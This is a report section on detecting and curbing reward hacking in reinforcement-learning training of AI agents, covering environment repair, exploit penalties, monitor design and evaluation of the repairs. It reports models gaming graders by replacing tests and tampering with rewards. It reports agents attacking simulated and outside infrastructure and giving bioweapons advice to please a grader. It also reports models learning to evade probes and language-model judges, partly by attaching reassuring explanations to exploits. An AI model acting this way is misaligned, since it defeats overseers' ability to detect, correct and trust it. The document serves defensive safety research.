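### Repairing tasks and giving agents a way to stop

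Anthropic says that environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that ran them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

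Anthropic showed what can happen without such checks by deliberately training an Opus model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. Besides attacking simulated infrastructure, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, give bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Because the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments in one training run, it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in a large, mixed run.

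Developers can find many broken tasks by running a known solution through the same servers and grader that the agents will use. They should do this shortly before each run, because a task that worked last month may depend on a machine that is now offline. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle.

Deleting every unsolved task would also remove some that are merely hard. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task in each attempt, it has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row and about a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row. Developers therefore need to inspect unsolved tasks, and can leave them out of training until somebody has confirmed that they work.

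Some broken tasks will get through, so agents also need a working way to stop. The Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint that attacked outside systems had tried to abort its task but couldn't. A command that ends the rollout and reports the obstacle would fix that, but the agent needs a reason to use it.

The reward for stopping is difficult to set. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a report that the task is impossible always earns 0.2. An agent would then earn more by giving up on any task it could solve less than 20 per cent of the time, including difficult tasks it should be learning from. An exploit that works nine times in ten would still earn far more than stopping. Developers would do better to include some tasks they know are impossible, give full reward for reporting that, and give no reward for the same report on a solvable task.

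Clear limits help too. Anthropic advises evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network has been left open by mistake, the second wording is false, and an agent may take it as evidence that the internet it can see is simulated.

### Discarding or penalising exploited rollouts

When developers can recognise an exploit during training, they can drop the rollout from the update or reduce its reward. Dropping the rollout only stops it from reinforcing the exploit, whereas reducing its reward also discourages the exploit.

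The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with tests it could replace compared both methods, using three training runs for each version. Their penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing.

| Response to a flagged exploit | How the monitor recognised exploits | Exploit rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | No monitor | about 79% |
| Discard | Correct labels | 0.9% |
| Penalise | Correct labels | about 0% |
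| Penalise | Correct labels, with 10% flipped at random | 15% on average |
| Penalise | A probe of the model's internal activity, about 80% accurate during training | 0% |

With correct labels, both methods also produced models that coded better than one trained without the loophole. The researchers could not explain this. Ordinary training runs have no perfect labels, so these results show the best either method could do.

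Exploits still rose slightly when the researchers tried to filter them out, because the filter kept rollouts in which the model both solved the problem and replaced the tests. Training therefore continued to reward replacing the tests. A filter should check for the forbidden action even when the answer is correct.

Penalties did more damage when the monitor was inaccurate. At 70 per cent accuracy, they suppressed exploits better than discarding did, but they also reduced coding performance more. The researchers think the model began to associate the penalties with parts of its code that were not exploits.

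Developers should also keep rollouts that contain exploits out of the training data for later models. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on an open agent model, describes running an agent on more than a million task instances and keeping the valid and complete records for training. The record of a successful exploit can look valid and complete, so such a filter may not remove it. OpenAI says it is strengthening its filters for synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

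### How large the penalty has to be

Whether a penalty works depends partly on how often honest work succeeds. Let R be the reward for passing and P the penalty for a flag. The agent solves the task honestly with probability s, and the exploit always passes. The monitor flags a share r of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. The average rewards are then:

exploit: R − rP

honest work: sR − fP

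Honest work earns more when

P(r − f) > R(1 − s)

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives an example in which the monitor is 90 per cent accurate and honest attempts succeed about 35 per cent of the time. If the reward R and the penalty P are both 3, the exploit earns 0.3 on average and honest work earns 0.75. The environment also gives 0.5 points for code that compiles, which brings the totals to the paper's figures of 0.8 and about 1.25.

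With the same monitor and penalty, the exploit earns more reward on average than honest work whenever honest work succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. The untrained model solves only about 12 per cent of the problems, so a model that finds the exploit early in training may still learn it. This could be why one of the three runs with a 90 per cent accurate monitor ended in reward hacking.

On an impossible task, s is 0, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points to make honest failure the better choice. Developers could raise it, but according to the paper, stronger interventions suppress more reward hacking while also making the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. Developers can avoid that trade-off by repairing the task.

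### When the model learns to fool the monitor

The formula assumes that the monitor's error rates stay fixed. In training, a model can learn which exploits the monitor misses, and those exploits then earn full reward.

The same paper tested this with ten runs for each version of the coding environment. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when training penalised exploits flagged by a probe or a language model judge. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were no more accurate at the start. This is because a real monitor tends to repeat the same mistake, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't provide.

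The judge tended to miss exploits that came with a reassuring explanation. The share of exploits with a block of explanation after the code was 5 per cent in unmonitored runs and 29 per cent in runs with the judge. The share with printed, labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains much of the failure.

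The probe failed in two stages. The model first used exploits that the probe had never detected well. Later, the model's internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. The model had learned this from the ordinary reward alone, without direct access to the probe.

These results seem to contradict the earlier comparison, in which a probe kept exploits at 0 per cent. The most likely reason is that the earlier probe was trained on examples from the same environment, while the newer paper's standard probe was trained on other data. When the newer paper also used examples from the environment, the probe suppressed exploits much better. The earlier runs were also shorter, at 200 steps instead of 400.

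A retrospective review can therefore supply useful training data for a monitor, because it finds real examples of the exploit. Even the better probe had limits, though. The model showed no sign of evading it when the researchers repeated the three runs it came from with the probe in place. But in seven runs with the training data in a different order, the model's internal activity shifted as much as it had with the standard probe, although exploits remained suppressed.

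Developers should keep a separate monitor out of training and use it only for measurement. If the monitor that sets the penalties is also the only one counting exploits, a falling count may just mean that the model has learned to avoid that monitor's detection.

### Why developers keep reasoning away from the grader

Penalising suspicious reasoning can fail to stop reward hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning, which often reveals an exploit more clearly than its actions do. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI raised this, the main objection to such penalties, in March 2025. The account of their study given here follows the summary in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

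If two rollouts use the same exploit but only one mentions it in its reasoning, a grader that penalises that one and rewards the other makes the model less likely to mention the exploit, while the exploit itself still earns reward. Discarding rollouts because their reasoning mentions the exploit has a similar effect, since the rollouts that don't mention it still enter the update and earn reward.

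Penalising only actions and final outputs may not fully avoid the problem. The paper cites later work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that output-only monitors can also fail in this way. Its own experiments cannot settle the question for reasoning because they used Qwen3-4B trained without a chain of thought.

Developers have sometimes trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders could read the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic made the same mistake with several Claude models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Accidental exposure may therefore do little harm in some cases, but it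 is a weaker test than deliberately penalising every suspicious thought. Anthropic traced its accidents to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards against them.

OpenAI's September guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, tell developers to penalise exploits through the grader but keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. A separate monitor may still read the reasoning, raise an alert and pause the run. Developers may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning by keeping the checkpoints where it looks cleanest, but this is much weaker than rewarding it on every rollout.

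OpenAI now checks during training how reliably monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. In November it also proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability, the first of which depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

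In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompt to tell the model that a certain exploit is acceptable or even wanted, then remove this instruction when they test or use the model. They aim to teach the model to exploit the task when it has permission, without making it more likely to break rules in general.

MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that went on from reward hacking to sabotage and deception. They found that inoculation prevented this wider misconduct and that penalising exploits with an accurate monitor reduced it. The inoculation result is more unusual because the method does not depend on stopping the exploits.

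It worked less well against the exploit in Qwen3-4B, giving only modest protection once the researchers removed the prompt. Coding performance also fell somewhat, and results varied widely between runs. A prompt that explicitly described the loophole also greatly reduced the benefit on other tasks. The two sets of results measure different things, since a model can keep a particular bad habit without becoming deceptive in other situations.

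Inoculation also doesn't contain an agent during training. It could suit a loophole that developers haven't been able to fix in a sealed coding task, but it would be a poor choice for exploits on shared servers, where telling agents they may break in could cause the damage developers are trying to prevent.

### Testing the repair

A falling exploit rate on the repaired tasks may only mean that the exploit no longer works. To find out whether the model has changed, developers can test checkpoints from before and after the repair on four kinds of task:

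| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The old task with its flaw restored in a sealed copy | Whether the model still uses the exploit |
| The old task with its flaw closed | Whether it still tries |
| A new impossible task with a working way to stop | Whether it looks for other exploits or reports the obstacle |
| An ordinary solvable task | Whether it still does honest work or gives up too easily |

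The new tasks should differ from the old ones in more than their subject. The Qwen3-4B researchers, for example, trained the model with one name for the test function and evaluated it with ten similar names. This showed that the model had learned to replace test functions in general, not just one with a particular name.

Anthropic had never tested agents on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has now added one to its pre-release tests, along with tasks that an agent can complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox. These tests cover the conditions behind the known incidents, but Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

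Both checkpoints need the same prompt, tools and time limit, because OpenAI found that its public harness and prompt could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some runs should be the maximum length developers plan to allow, since agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. Developers would need about 280 independent runs per checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the exploit rate from 5 to 1 per cent. If they see no exploits in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

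A good result may also mean that the model recognised the test. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking test recognition and setting levels of it that would block further progress. Reviewers can check for it by comparing results on tasks that look more and less like tests, but they can't rule it out completely.

Developers should then use the results to decide what the model may do next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and only then restored limited access. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety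 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could include exploit rates before and after a repair. Developers could also repeat the tests on later checkpoints, since new tasks may reward the same habit again.
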